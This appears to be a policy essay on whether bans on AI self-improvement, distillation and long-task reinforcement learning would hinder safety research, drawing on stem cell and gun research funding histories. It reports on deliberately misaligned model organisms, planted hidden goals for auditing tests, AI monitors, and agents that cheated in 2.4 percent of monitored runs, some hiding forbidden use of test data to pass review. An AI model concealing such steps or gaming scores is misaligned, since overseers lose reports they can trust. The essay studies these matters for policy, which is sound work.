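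Testing whether auditors can find a flaw in a model can help a government decide how much access outside auditors should get. But the test works only if somebody knows what the flaw is, and the surest way to know is to put it there deliberately. If auditors examine an ordinary commercial model and find nothing, they may have missed a flaw or the model may not have had one.

Model organisms, models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them, needn't be large. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced broadly harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. A ban that applied only above a reasonable size threshold would allow such work. But findings from small models may not hold for the largest ones, so some researchers will still want to train large models to misbehave.

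Some safety research uses distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. People may one day have to supervise models with far more knowledge than they have. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so researchers imitate it by training a strong model on a weak model's answers. In the best-known version, published by OpenAI in 2023, a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the training answers for GPT-4. With an adjustment to the training objective, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weaker model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this work by identifying when the strong model can already answer correctly, to improve on the weak supervision.

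Training a more capable model on a less capable model's outputs is literally distillation, but it is nearly the opposite of what lawmakers object to, which is copying a powerful model cheaply. A law that defined distillation as training on another model's outputs would ban both.

### How much of the work AI already does

Ordinary safety teams use the same tools as other AI researchers, so the more AI research already relies on AI, the more a broad ban on automated AI research would disrupt their work.

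Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research in August 2026, based on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its July work records, messages and documents. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. IT之家 reported that the share rose above 90 percent when it also included tasks on which Claude and a person worked together, so a law against any AI collaboration would affect nearly all of the work.

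On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI counts only tasks its researchers choose to delegate, so some of the rise may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. On an average day, each researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays, though a long run can produce rubbish. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

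METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of model improvement had roughly doubled, based on benchmark scores that have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

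In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from these figures that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to that progress, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

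Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical, pointing out that these benchmarks consist of problems with answers a computer can check. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents tackled the research questions of unpublished conference papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. If agents continue to have this problem, a ban on automation would hinder safety research relatively little, since so much of it consists of open-ended questions. But the success rate nearly tripled in seven months, so the failures seen last summer may not be a reliable guide for long.

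### Five projects under three bans

The table shows how three bans, each worded fairly broadly, would likely affect five ordinary kinds of safety project. The ban on self-improvement covers any AI-run training of a developer's own models. The ban on distillation covers training on any other model's outputs. The third ban covers reinforcement learning on tasks that take several hours or more.

| Project | Ban on self-improvement | Ban on distillation | Ban on reinforcement learning for long tasks |
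|---|---|---|---|
| Agents search for ways to make a model more honest | Stopped for the developer's own models, probably legal for others | Legal if no other model supplies training data | Legal with existing agents |
| Researchers give a model a hidden goal, to test auditors | Legal | Stopped if another model writes the training texts | Legal, unless the goal concerns long tasks |
| A weak model teaches a strong one | Legal if people run the experiment | Stopped | Legal |
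| Researchers watch how cheating develops as an agent trains on day-long tasks | Legal if people run the experiment | Usually legal | Stopped |
| Researchers study the inside of a finished model | Legal | Legal | Legal |

These five entries are not a representative sample of the field, so the number marked "stopped" does not indicate the share of research at risk. They do show that the dual-use argument has to be made separately for each method. The claim that "a training ban" would cripple safety research is too vague to assess unless it specifies which method is banned.

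Some of the stopped projects could continue in another form. Marks and colleagues used texts written by another model to plant the flaw in their own model. People could write such texts by hand, but at much greater expense. People who know little about a subject could replace the weak model, and studying them might be closer to the problem researchers care about. Chen and colleagues forbade their agents to distil from themselves or from any stronger model, because they wanted the gains to come from the agents' ideas. Automated safety research of that kind would need few changes under a ban on distillation.

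The study of cheating during long tasks would be much harder to do without the banned method. To learn what several days of reinforcement learning do to an agent, a researcher has to train an agent that way and observe the result, because experiments with shorter tasks would measure something else.

None of the three bans would initially affect interpretability research on finished models. (The Sanders–Casar bill would restrict this research more, because it would outlaw possession of many of those models.) Over several years, though, a ban on long-task training would leave researchers studying old agents. Automated safety research would have the same problem, because the agents that did well in Chen and colleagues' study belong to a generation of models that developers train heavily by reinforcement learning.

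### Telling safety work from capability work

The bans in the table would do less damage to safety research if enforcers could recognise it and allow it. To recognise it, they could look at the code, the computing power or the purpose.

The code as a whole is nearly useless for telling safety research from capability research. Chen and colleagues' agents work in a loop in which they propose a method, train a model and read the rankings. If someone replaced the honesty tests with mathematics tests, the same program would do automated capability research. It already tests general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, so that it can reject any method that makes a model less capable. To convert it, someone would only have to make high scores on those tests the goal instead of requiring a minimum.

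An inspector could, however, look for the part of the program that defines the score, which is short and fairly easy to read. But many safety targets are also commercial ones. Chen and colleagues' ten faults include hallucination (making claims that a source doesn't support), caving in to users and following instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. A company would pay to fix all of these even if it had no interest in safety. A legislature might still permit such work, but it could not then assume that everything it permitted was unrelated to making better products.

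Computing power separates large projects from small ones. Each method in the study used about half an hour on a single chip, and a ban could restrain a frontier laboratory without covering anything so small. But capability researchers can also test ideas on small models and save the large run for the best one. Some safety work is large too, and Chen and colleagues also ran teams of 12 agents for a week each on models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights.

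Anthropic published a breakdown of its company-wide computing for one week in July 2026, and IT之家 reported its warning that safety research usually needs far less computing than frontier training. A low share for safety therefore doesn't prove low effort. Outsiders have not checked the breakdown. METR had planned to, but Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures.

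The remaining test is purpose, which courts routinely judge in other areas of law. The system used by Chen and colleagues offers a practical way to document it. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper stating its method, data and reasons. The system then locked the paper so that nobody could rewrite it after seeing the results. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules, and another checked that it matched the paper. An inspector with records like these for every experiment in a company would know far more about its purposes than one who had to interview the staff.

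Still, such records are reliable only if the agents that write them are honest. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their agents' runs and found cheating in 2.4 percent, or about 38. In some of those, an agent concealed a forbidden step, such as using test data, so that its method would pass review. Those agents stood to gain only a higher score. A company with billions of dollars at stake in its next model would have a stronger incentive to mislabel its work as safety research.

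Ginns and colleagues propose another approach, which sorts an AI researcher's actions by how hard they would be to reverse. Routine experiments would go ahead at full speed, but a change to the next model's training, or to the tests it must pass, would need a person's approval whatever the reason for it. Nobody would have to prove a motive, though honest safety teams would also have to wait for approval.

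A law can roughly separate a method's use in safety research from its use in capability work, though it will let through some capability work and block some safety research. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Would safety be worse off?

A ban that reduces safety research does not necessarily reduce safety. If a ban stopped everyone from training agents on day-long tasks, it would remove the hazard along with the research, and it would be odd to count the lost research against the ban.

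This reply works well if people everywhere obey the ban, but less well if developers abroad keep using the method or the legislature plans to lift the ban later. Ginns and colleagues argue that a moratorium succeeds only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agrees to it and others can verify that they comply, and they don't expect such an agreement. A country that banned the method on its own could lose the research and still face much of the hazard.

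Supporters of limits also reply that automation may help capability research more than safety research. Suppose that a dangerous level of capability is five years away at today's pace. If AI then doubles the pace of capability research and makes safety research 1.5 times as fast, the dangerous level arrives in two and a half years. By then, safety researchers have done the equivalent of 3.75 years of work at today's pace instead of five, so they are less prepared even though they worked faster.

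Had AI tripled the pace of safety research instead, they would have done 7.5 years' worth in the same time. A ban that returned both kinds of research to their old pace would help in the first case and hurt in the second. The crux is therefore the ratio between the two speedups. (This assumes that the danger depends on capability and not on the date, and that a year of safety work is worth the same whenever it happens. Neither is quite true. Some safety research is only possible once the more capable models exist.)

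METR's figure of 1.9 is a reasonable guess at the capability speedup in one company. Nobody has published a comparable figure for safety, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the safety speedup could be very large for faults that already have good tests.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) give reasons in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* to expect a smaller speedup for the rest. They point out that a capability researcher can usually train a model, measure what matters, adjust the model and repeat. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model will behave well when it has real power, but giving it that power to find out would be reckless. The researcher has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and model organisms, and then judge how much they prove. Agents are good at improving a score, but it is much harder to check whether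 they are good at deciding what the score means.

They worry more that automated safety research could produce convincing but wrong reports, even if no agent attempts sabotage. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistake, so ten agreeing studies may provide little more evidence than one. In most sciences, somebody finds such errors later. For example, OpenAI released a batch of AI-written mathematics on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI. But if a report wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe, the company might not find the error until after it has deployed the model.

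Bowkis and colleagues also describe the plan that many people have in mind when they talk about automating alignment. One generation of agents gathers evidence that the next is safe, and the next then joins the workforce and does the same for its successor. This is recursive self-improvement (RSI) with a safety check at every step, so a serious ban on RSI would forbid it, however carefully the ban was drafted. How regrettable that would be depends on whether the checks would work, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt.

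On balance, current evidence suggests that automation speeds up capability research more than safety research as a whole, except in work on narrow, well-measured faults. This supports limits on automated AI research if they actually slow capability progress. It does not justify banning model organisms or weak-to-strong training, which contribute very little to frontier progress.

### Misdirected rules and unfinished research

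Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that regulation aimed at the wrong danger could "even impede breakthroughs that could help to make AI safe". Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reason not to, because a more capable successor with different goals would threaten it, much as an AI more capable than people might threaten them. If so, self-improvement is less likely to lead to disaster than most accounts assume, and lawmakers should pay more attention to other dangers.

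This gives opponents of the 2026 bills less support than it first appears to. Salib is writing about AI systems that choose to improve themselves, whereas the bills are about companies that direct AI systems to do so, and those companies report that the work is going well. Salib also predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems could decide, and METR's figures show no sign of that at Anthropic. He does not oppose regulation either, and states that his arguments "do not counsel against careful regulation". His remark about impeding breakthroughs is a general caution without an example, though the weak-to-strong experiments would serve as one if a legislature defined distillation carelessly.

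The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, takes the other side. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), urged governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done", and cited the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, in support. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, went further and called on Anthropic to stop pursuing RSI and to push for a law that would also bind its competitors.

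The dual-use argument applies most strongly to Brakel's condition, because the limit must allow the research that would make RSI safe. This is no difficulty if researchers can learn enough from finished models, small experiments and theory. But if they have to watch one strong model train another, as Sonnet 5 trained the early Opus 4.8, a complete ban would prevent anyone from meeting the condition for lifting it. Brakel asks for a limit rather than a ban, which leaves some room for such research. Chen and colleagues got most of their results from models with two to seven billion weights, far smaller than frontier models, so much of the research might fit under a limit that still restrained the leading companies. An exemption could allow the rest, though exemptions have their own problems.

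### The polyoma experiments

Molecular biologists faced the same circular problem in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, a technique called recombinant DNA. Because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, some biologists feared that an escaped strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

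The pause was voluntary and short. In February 1975, attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume under graded precautions. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, which required little more than ordinary good practice, to P4, which required the kind of sealed cabinets and airlocks used for the deadliest germs.

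Nobody knew whether the danger was real. The obvious way to find out was to put a virus into bacteria and expose animals to them. Polyoma virus was suitable because it infects mice very easily, causes tumours in newborn rodents and is not known to harm people. But the rules treated putting an animal tumour virus into *E. coli* as most hazardous, so the experiment to measure the risk needed a P4 laboratory. The NIH scientists planning it, led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, had to wait for one.

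Rowe and Martin, with Mark Israel and Hardy Chan, published the main results in *Science* in March 1979. Mice that ate live bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not become infected. Some purified preparations, which carried two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, infected mice when injected, but far less efficiently than the virus itself. Putting the virus into bacteria had made it much less dangerous. The team had tested one virus in weakened laboratory strains, so the result could not show that every possible combination was safe, but they had chosen a virus that ought to have revealed the danger if any virus would.

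The NIH had by then begun to relax its rules. Expert meetings had concluded that the original fears were exaggerated, and a revision took effect in January 1979. A further revision in January 1980 allowed most work with the standard laboratory strain at the lowest level of containment. The polyoma results supported this change, but they were not the only reason for it.

This history gives the dual-use argument mixed support. The restriction delayed, but did not stop, the research that could show whether the restriction was necessary. Less than three years passed between the guidelines and the publication, and the experiments took up some of that time. The team could eventually proceed because the guidelines set out the conditions for doing so, which a flat prohibition would not have done.

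Biologists could keep the bacteria in a sealed room and settle a fairly precise question with some mice, but no single experiment could settle whether RSI is safe, since each generation of models is a new thing to test. A model capable of hacking its way out is also harder to contain than a bacterium that scientists have weakened on purpose. These differences support stricter rules than the biologists had. But polyoma virus did not become more dangerous while Rowe and Martin waited for their laboratory. If one country's safety researchers waited as long while developers elsewhere kept up the pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, the researchers would miss the chance to study about five years' worth of progress at the 2024 and 2025 rate as it happened.

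## Whether withdrawing public money stalls a field

The guidelines that kept Rowe and Martin waiting for a laboratory applied only to researchers with NIH money. A company could have done the same experiments without following them. Every ban on public funding leaves privately funded work unrestricted in this way, yet critics of such bans predict that the field will stall.

Two American restrictions provide the best test. After the federal government limited its support for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, American output fell far behind for about three years and then largely recovered. After Congress attached a condition to public money for gun violence research in 1996, the field stopped growing for about fifteen years, even though the condition never prohibited the research.

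### The stem cell rules

Human embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any of the body's 200 or so cell types. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. A stem cell line is a population of these cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Other laboratories can use a line for years once a scientist has derived it, but deriving it destroys the embryo.

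Congress had already barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. The ban, known as the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, became law in January 1996 as a rider, a condition attached to a spending bill, and Congress has renewed it every year since. It also kept public money out of much research on fertility treatment. Privately funded research could continue, and Thomson did his work with funds from Geron, a biotechnology company.

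The rider left it unclear whether federal money could pay for research on privately derived cells. In 1999 the health department's chief lawyer concluded that it could, because the cells were not embryos. The NIH published guidelines in August 2000 and invited applications. George W. Bush became president and put the applications on hold before the NIH had made any grants.

In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise on embryonic stem cells. Federal money could pay for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for deriving or studying new ones. States, companies and charities could still fund any of this work. The policy brought the first federal grants for embryonic stem cell research, so American scientists lost only money they had expected but not yet received.

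A researcher who used federal funds for approved stem cell lines and private funds for new ones also had to keep two laboratories, with separate staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, found this discouraging. "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field," he said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

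### Measuring the American shortfall

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much of this research Americans would have done without the policy and the uncertainty before it. For comparison, they chose a similar field that the policy did not affect, RNA interference (RNAi), which is a way of switching off particular genes. Both fields took off in 1998 after breakthroughs in the United States and spread abroad at similar rates until 2001. Their laboratory methods differ so much that researchers could not easily move from one to the other. Levine (2008) used the same comparison.

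Furman and colleagues began with 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a report the NIH had prepared for the Bush administration, and 51 on RNAi. For each year from 1996 to 2007, they counted the papers that cited each core paper and sorted them by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. Anyone who used human embryonic stem cells in those years would almost have to cite one of the 16, though people also cite papers for other reasons.

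The method then compares ratios. Suppose American and foreign researchers each publish 100 follow-on papers a year on stem cells and 100 on RNAi. Some years later, Americans publish 150 stem cell papers and foreigners 300, while each group publishes 300 papers on RNAi. The ratio of American to foreign papers has halved in stem cells and stayed the same in RNAi, so the estimated shortfall is 50 percent, even though Americans are publishing more stem cell papers than before. Furman and colleagues' statistical model makes this comparison after adjusting for each core paper's popularity and age and for the calendar year.

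They also repeated the analysis with two other comparison groups. The first was the articles printed just before and after the core stem cell papers in the same journals, whatever their subject. The second was papers on stem cells from adults or animals. The table gives the estimated American shortfall for each.

| Comparison group | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 51% | 59% | 29% |
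| Neighbouring articles in the same journals | 37% | 46% | 23% |
| Other stem cell research | 28%, could be chance | 36% | None |

The drop in 2002 and 2003 is the safest finding because it appears in every row, but its size is less certain. Furman and colleagues distrust the comparison in the last row because researchers who gave up on embryonic cells could have moved into other stem cell work. Their concern is reasonable, but such moves would have raised American output in the comparison group and made the shortfall look bigger, and that row has the smallest shortfall. Perhaps American stem cell science as a whole was falling behind, either because the policy hurt laboratories that used both kinds of cell or for some unrelated reason.

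The figures for 2001 are harder to attribute to the policy. Bush announced it in August, and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so researchers had started most of that year's papers before the announcement. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to the disputed 2000 election and the frozen applications. That is plausible, but it leaves little time for the effect to appear in publications. The RNAi comparison also shows a 36 percent shortfall in 1999, two years before the policy, when there were so few papers that the gap could easily be chance.

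Americans published 442 papers citing the core stem cell work up to the end of 2001 and 1,604 in the six years after that, so "stalled" is too strong a word for the field even in the bad years. They did fall behind a field that was growing quickly. Some of the gap may also reflect foreign laboratories that expanded because the Americans were struggling, which would widen the gap without reducing American output.

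In 2007 the best estimate of American output was still 21 percent below the expected level. The reported error implies a range from about half the expected output to a fifth above it, so the difference was not statistically significant. Furman and colleagues have good evidence that output recovered, but the recovery may not have been complete.

### Who recovered, and who paid

The recovery was uneven. Over the whole period after the policy, output fell by an average of about 33 percent at the 25 leading American research universities and about 46 percent at other American institutions. The leading universities had almost caught up from 2004 onwards, while the rest had only partly recovered by 2007. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

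Furman and colleagues' interviews suggest that money explains much of the difference between universities. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, out of about $550 million for all stem cell research. Furman and colleagues estimate from public pledges and company support that private funding for embryonic work roughly equalled federal funding in the years after the policy. A university with wealthy alumni could therefore build and staff a second laboratory, while one that relied on federal grants usually could not.

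California's programme was far larger but came too late to start the recovery. In November 2004 the state's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, but lawsuits delayed them until 2007. New Jersey became the first state to pay out project grants, in December 2005. American output had begun to catch up in 2004, so private donors and companies are the better explanation for the start of the recovery, although state money may have kept it going.

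*An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) covers the same period and draws on the papers themselves. A search found 1,392 articles published between November 1998 and the end of 2004, of which only 132 used or derived human embryonic stem cells. From 2002, Americans published significantly fewer of these than researchers elsewhere. But American institutions were still entering the field, and they made up 21 of the 50 that published their first such paper in 2004. The policy seems to have slowed American researchers more than it deterred them from entering the field.

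The papers used a narrow range of cells. Sixty-nine of the 132 used only federally approved lines from Wisconsin, and only 19 used or derived lines that the government had not approved. The policy can explain only part of this, because many of the papers were by foreign scientists who were free to use other cells. The Wisconsin lines were easy to get, and laboratories everywhere ordered them. The policy probably gave Americans another reason to do so.

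One objection to using publication counts is that they do not measure progress. A hundred studies of the same few cell lines might teach scientists less than fifty studies of varied ones, and mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, which made them less useful for treating patients. But the American papers that Owen-Smith and McCormick found had appeared in more influential journals on average than the foreign ones. Publication counts reflect neither the quality and variety of the cell lines nor the influence of the journals. Furman and colleagues' method also misses work that began from a new starting point and no longer cited the core papers, so a scientist who left for a better idea would count as a loss.

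In March 2009 President Barack Obama lifted the restriction on newer embryonic stem cell lines, and the NIH approved the first of them that December. Dickey–Wicker stayed in force, so deriving a line still required private money. Early publication figures don't settle whether the lack of federal support had been holding American researchers back. According to *The race is on*, American publication slowed relative to other countries between 2008 and 2010 and fell in the final year. But few papers from new grants would have appeared by then, and scientists could already reprogram adult cells to behave much like embryonic ones.

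### Gun violence and a rule against advocacy

Jay Dickey was also responsible for the second restriction. In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, paid for studies that linked gun ownership to deaths and injuries. With the support of the National Rifle Association, Dickey added a rider to the 1996 spending bill that barred the agency from using its injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress later extended similar language to other agencies, including the NIH by 2011.

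A researcher could obey this restriction and still count gunshot wounds, or study whether locked storage prevents suicides. But Congress also cut the CDC's budget by $2.6 million, exactly the amount the agency had been spending on firearm injury research, as *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* recounts. Officials understood that Congress disapproved of the research, and the agency all but stopped funding it. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, describe officials and researchers who were unsure what they could still study.

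*Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence* (Stark and Shah, 2017) estimated how federal research funding and the number of publications usually rise with the death rate across the 30 leading causes of death in the United States. If gun violence had followed that pattern, it would have received about $1.4 billion in federal research money between 2004 and 2015. It received $22 million, or 1.6 percent of that. Researchers would have published about 38,900 papers, but they published 1,738, or 4.5 percent. No other cause on the list had so few papers for its death rate.

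Stark and Shah found that gun violence killed about as many people as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but received 0.7 percent as much research money. The Trace (2017), a news outlet that covers gun violence, reported that the comparison angered critics. Sepsis is an awkward match because it often develops from another illness, and research on it serves many patients whose deaths doctors record under another cause. Stark and Shah also made fairer comparisons with road accidents and poisonings, and gun violence had less money and fewer papers than either.

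The larger problem is that the study's figures begin eight years after the rider, so they cannot show how the rider changed funding. Relative to the death toll, falls received even less money than gun violence did, although Congress had never passed a rider about falls. Governments spend little on injury research in general, so some of the $1.4 billion would have been missing whatever Congress did in 1996.

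A longer series shows the timing. Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, calculated gun violence papers as a share of all papers in the relevant disciplines and used a statistical method to find the years when the trend changed. The share grew by about 18 percent a year from 1984 to 1996, then was roughly flat until 2002. It fell by about 8 percent a year until 2011, when it was less than half its 2002 level, and then grew by about 20 percent a year until 2018.

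The method Chien and colleagues used did not take the date of Congress's action as an input, yet it put the end of the growth in 1996, which is good evidence that the rider had an effect. A falling share does not always mean fewer papers, because the rest of science was growing. An earlier count they cite found that the number of gun violence papers stayed roughly level between 1999 and 2012. Ladapo and colleagues also found that papers on guns and young people increased less between 1991 and 2010 than would be expected from research on other causes of death.

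Researchers may instead have left the field because gun homicides in the United States fell sharply during the 1990s and other subjects became more pressing. Chien and colleagues' separate results for each discipline are slight evidence against this. Growth ended in 1996 in clinical medicine, in 1998 in the life sciences and only in 2001 in the social sciences, where fewer researchers depended on the CDC. If falling crime had caused the loss of interest, criminologists should have been among the first to leave. But once the social sciences' share began to fall, it fell faster than that of the life sciences, which is hard to explain by a rule about health funding. The rider probably stopped the growth, and other causes probably contributed to the decline that followed.

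### What counts as a chilling effect

Strictly, a chilling effect is the loss of lawful research to fear or a misreading of the law. It excludes research that the law forbids and research lost because its funding ended. People often use the term for the whole loss of gun research, which makes it too broad to be useful.

In a hypothetical example, an agency would have funded 20 studies. A new law bans two of them, and the legislature withdraws the money for another ten. Eight lawful, funded studies remain, but nervous officials approve only three. The total loss is 17 studies, five of them due to the chilling effect. Clearer wording in the law could recover those five, but not the ten that lost their funding.

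At the CDC, the budget cut and the fear arrived together, so their effects are nearly impossible to separate. The NIH is a cleaner case because the rider did not apply to it for about fifteen years after 1996, and the CDC's budget cut did not affect its funds. Yet Stark and Shah's $22 million covers twelve years of funding from all the federal agencies in their database, including the NIH. If NIH officials turned down good proposals on guns before 2011, or scientists never sent them, that was a chilling effect in the strict sense. Nobody has measured how much of the low funding was due to fear and how much to lack of interest.

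The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, was one agency that kept funding gun studies throughout, as Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*. It supported work on policing and crime and had much less to spend than the health agencies, so it could not replace them in research on suicide or accidents. Lin and colleagues traced 60 studies from 1985 to 2022 to its funding, and only 4 of them were about suicide.

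### When the money came back

In January 2013, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, President Obama told the health agencies in a memorandum that the rider did not forbid research on gun violence. If misreading the rider had been the only obstacle to research, the memorandum should have removed it. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* counts three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury in the period that followed. Congress still had not set aside any money for the subject.

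Congress funded gun violence research for the 2020 budget year with $25 million, split equally between the CDC and the NIH. Lin and colleagues found that five federal agencies then gave about $53.7 million a year between 2020 and 2022. (Their text gives that figure as $536,600, but the amounts in their table add up to a hundred times that.) *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* gives a consistent figure of more than $150 million from the CDC and NIH over the three years. Stark and Shah counted an average of under $2 million a year before 2016. Their methods differ from those of Lin and colleagues, but that could hardly explain a nearly thirtyfold difference.

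Congress never repealed the Dickey Amendment. Research shrank after it passed and grew again under the same wording once federal money arrived, so the wording alone cannot have stopped the work. The new money doesn't fully explain the revival either, because Chien and colleagues found that publications had been growing quickly since about 2011. Grants from private foundations and public alarm about mass shootings both came before the federal money.

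The long gap in funding did some lasting damage. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* describes firearm data afterwards as badly fragmented, good enough for narrow studies but not for much else. The field also needed new people, since a student who chose another subject in 1998 was in mid-career by 2020. According to *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, the federal agencies have since paid for training programmes as well as projects, because a grant is of little use if nobody is left who can do the work.

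The restored support is not secure. The CDC's violence prevention division lost an estimated three quarters of its staff in 2025, according to the University of Michigan. The president's budget request and the House bill for 2026 both removed the CDC's share of the gun research money. Congress kept it, giving the CDC and the NIH $12.5 million each, according to the *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association that represents social scientists in Washington. If the CDC lacks the staff to award its share, it may still fund less research than it used to.

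### Why one field recovered sooner

Stem cell researchers could raise money elsewhere, from companies that hoped to sell treatments, from patients' families and wealthy donors who hoped for cures, and from several states that wanted the jobs. Gun researchers had a few private foundations and a small programme at the Justice Department. No industry expected to profit from their findings, and the gun industry had reason to dislike them.

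That difference is consistent with the results, but two cases cannot prove that it caused them, and the restrictions also differed in other ways. The stem cell policy told researchers exactly which lines they could use and funded work on them. The gun rider was vague, and Congress had punished the agency that received it. Clear wording might explain the quicker recovery of stem cell research just as well as rich donors do.

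Comparing universities within the stem cell case gives better evidence. Harvard and a small state university faced the same policy, but the universities that could raise private money recovered sooner and more fully. This isn't conclusive either, because leading universities have other advantages, such as famous scientists and foreign contacts. Still, it is the closest thing to a fair test of whether other funders matter, and it suggests that they matter a great deal.

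It also suggests that other funders have to be ready when public money is withdrawn. Harvard's institute opened three years after Bush's announcement, and California's bonds took longer. Other funders may also cut back at the same time. The Trace reported that in 2025 the governor of New Jersey proposed cutting the budget of the state's own gun violence research centre by a third, partly because federal support was about to shrink.

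### Who pays for AI safety research

In AI safety, most of the alternative funders are already in place. Companies probably spend the most, though they rarely publish their safety spending. The five or so developers that California's SB 27 would cover each spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. If each spent 1 percent of that minimum on safety, the total would be about $50 million a year, and their actual budgets are much larger.

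Philanthropy is the next source of funding, at least in the United States. In February 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months.

The American government spends little on AI safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, has received about $10 million a year, less than half of what Congress sets aside for gun violence research. The National Science Foundation also funds some safety work at universities. Britain spends far more through its AI Security Institute, which had a budget of about £66 million in 2025.

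These figures cover different things and cannot be added up, but they are enough for a rough judgement. If Congress barred federal money for safety research that used a particular training method, the field as a whole would probably not stall. Its position is closer to that of stem cell research than gun violence research, and it is better off than stem cell research was in 2001 because private funders already support it. A British government bar could do more damage, since that government pays for a larger share of the work.

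Stanford or Berkeley could turn to donors and companies, as Harvard did, but a group at a less famous university that relied on one federal grant might have to stop. Safety research is cheaper than stem cell research in some respects, since Turner and Soligo's misbehaving models can run on a laptop. But if Congress copied the stem cell rules on separate laboratories, privately funded work on the restricted method could not use a computing cluster bought with federal money, so the university would have to buy or rent another.

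Whether research survives the loss of public money depends as much on its subject as on the university. Companies will pay for work that makes their products more reliable, such as reducing false statements or blocking jailbreaks, but they have much less reason to pay outsiders to show that a product is dangerous. As with gun research, the industry under study will not replace the lost funding for this kind of independent testing, or will do so on terms that compromise the researchers' independence. The researchers must then rely on donors, few of whom are large.

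Donors' wealth can also depend on the AI industry. Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's most important donors, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If a broad ban on training methods cut the value of AI companies, donors with shares in them would have less to give just when researchers were asking for more. Stem cell donors seldom had this problem, because few of them had made their fortunes from embryo research.

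A bar on public funding could also block the whole of a grant that is only partly public, unless the rules let the other partners continue without the public share. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund, in July 2025 with £15 million from public, charitable and company sources, and it had grown to £27 million by February 2026 after OpenAI joined. Mixing money like this is normally sensible, because a small public contribution can attract a larger private one.

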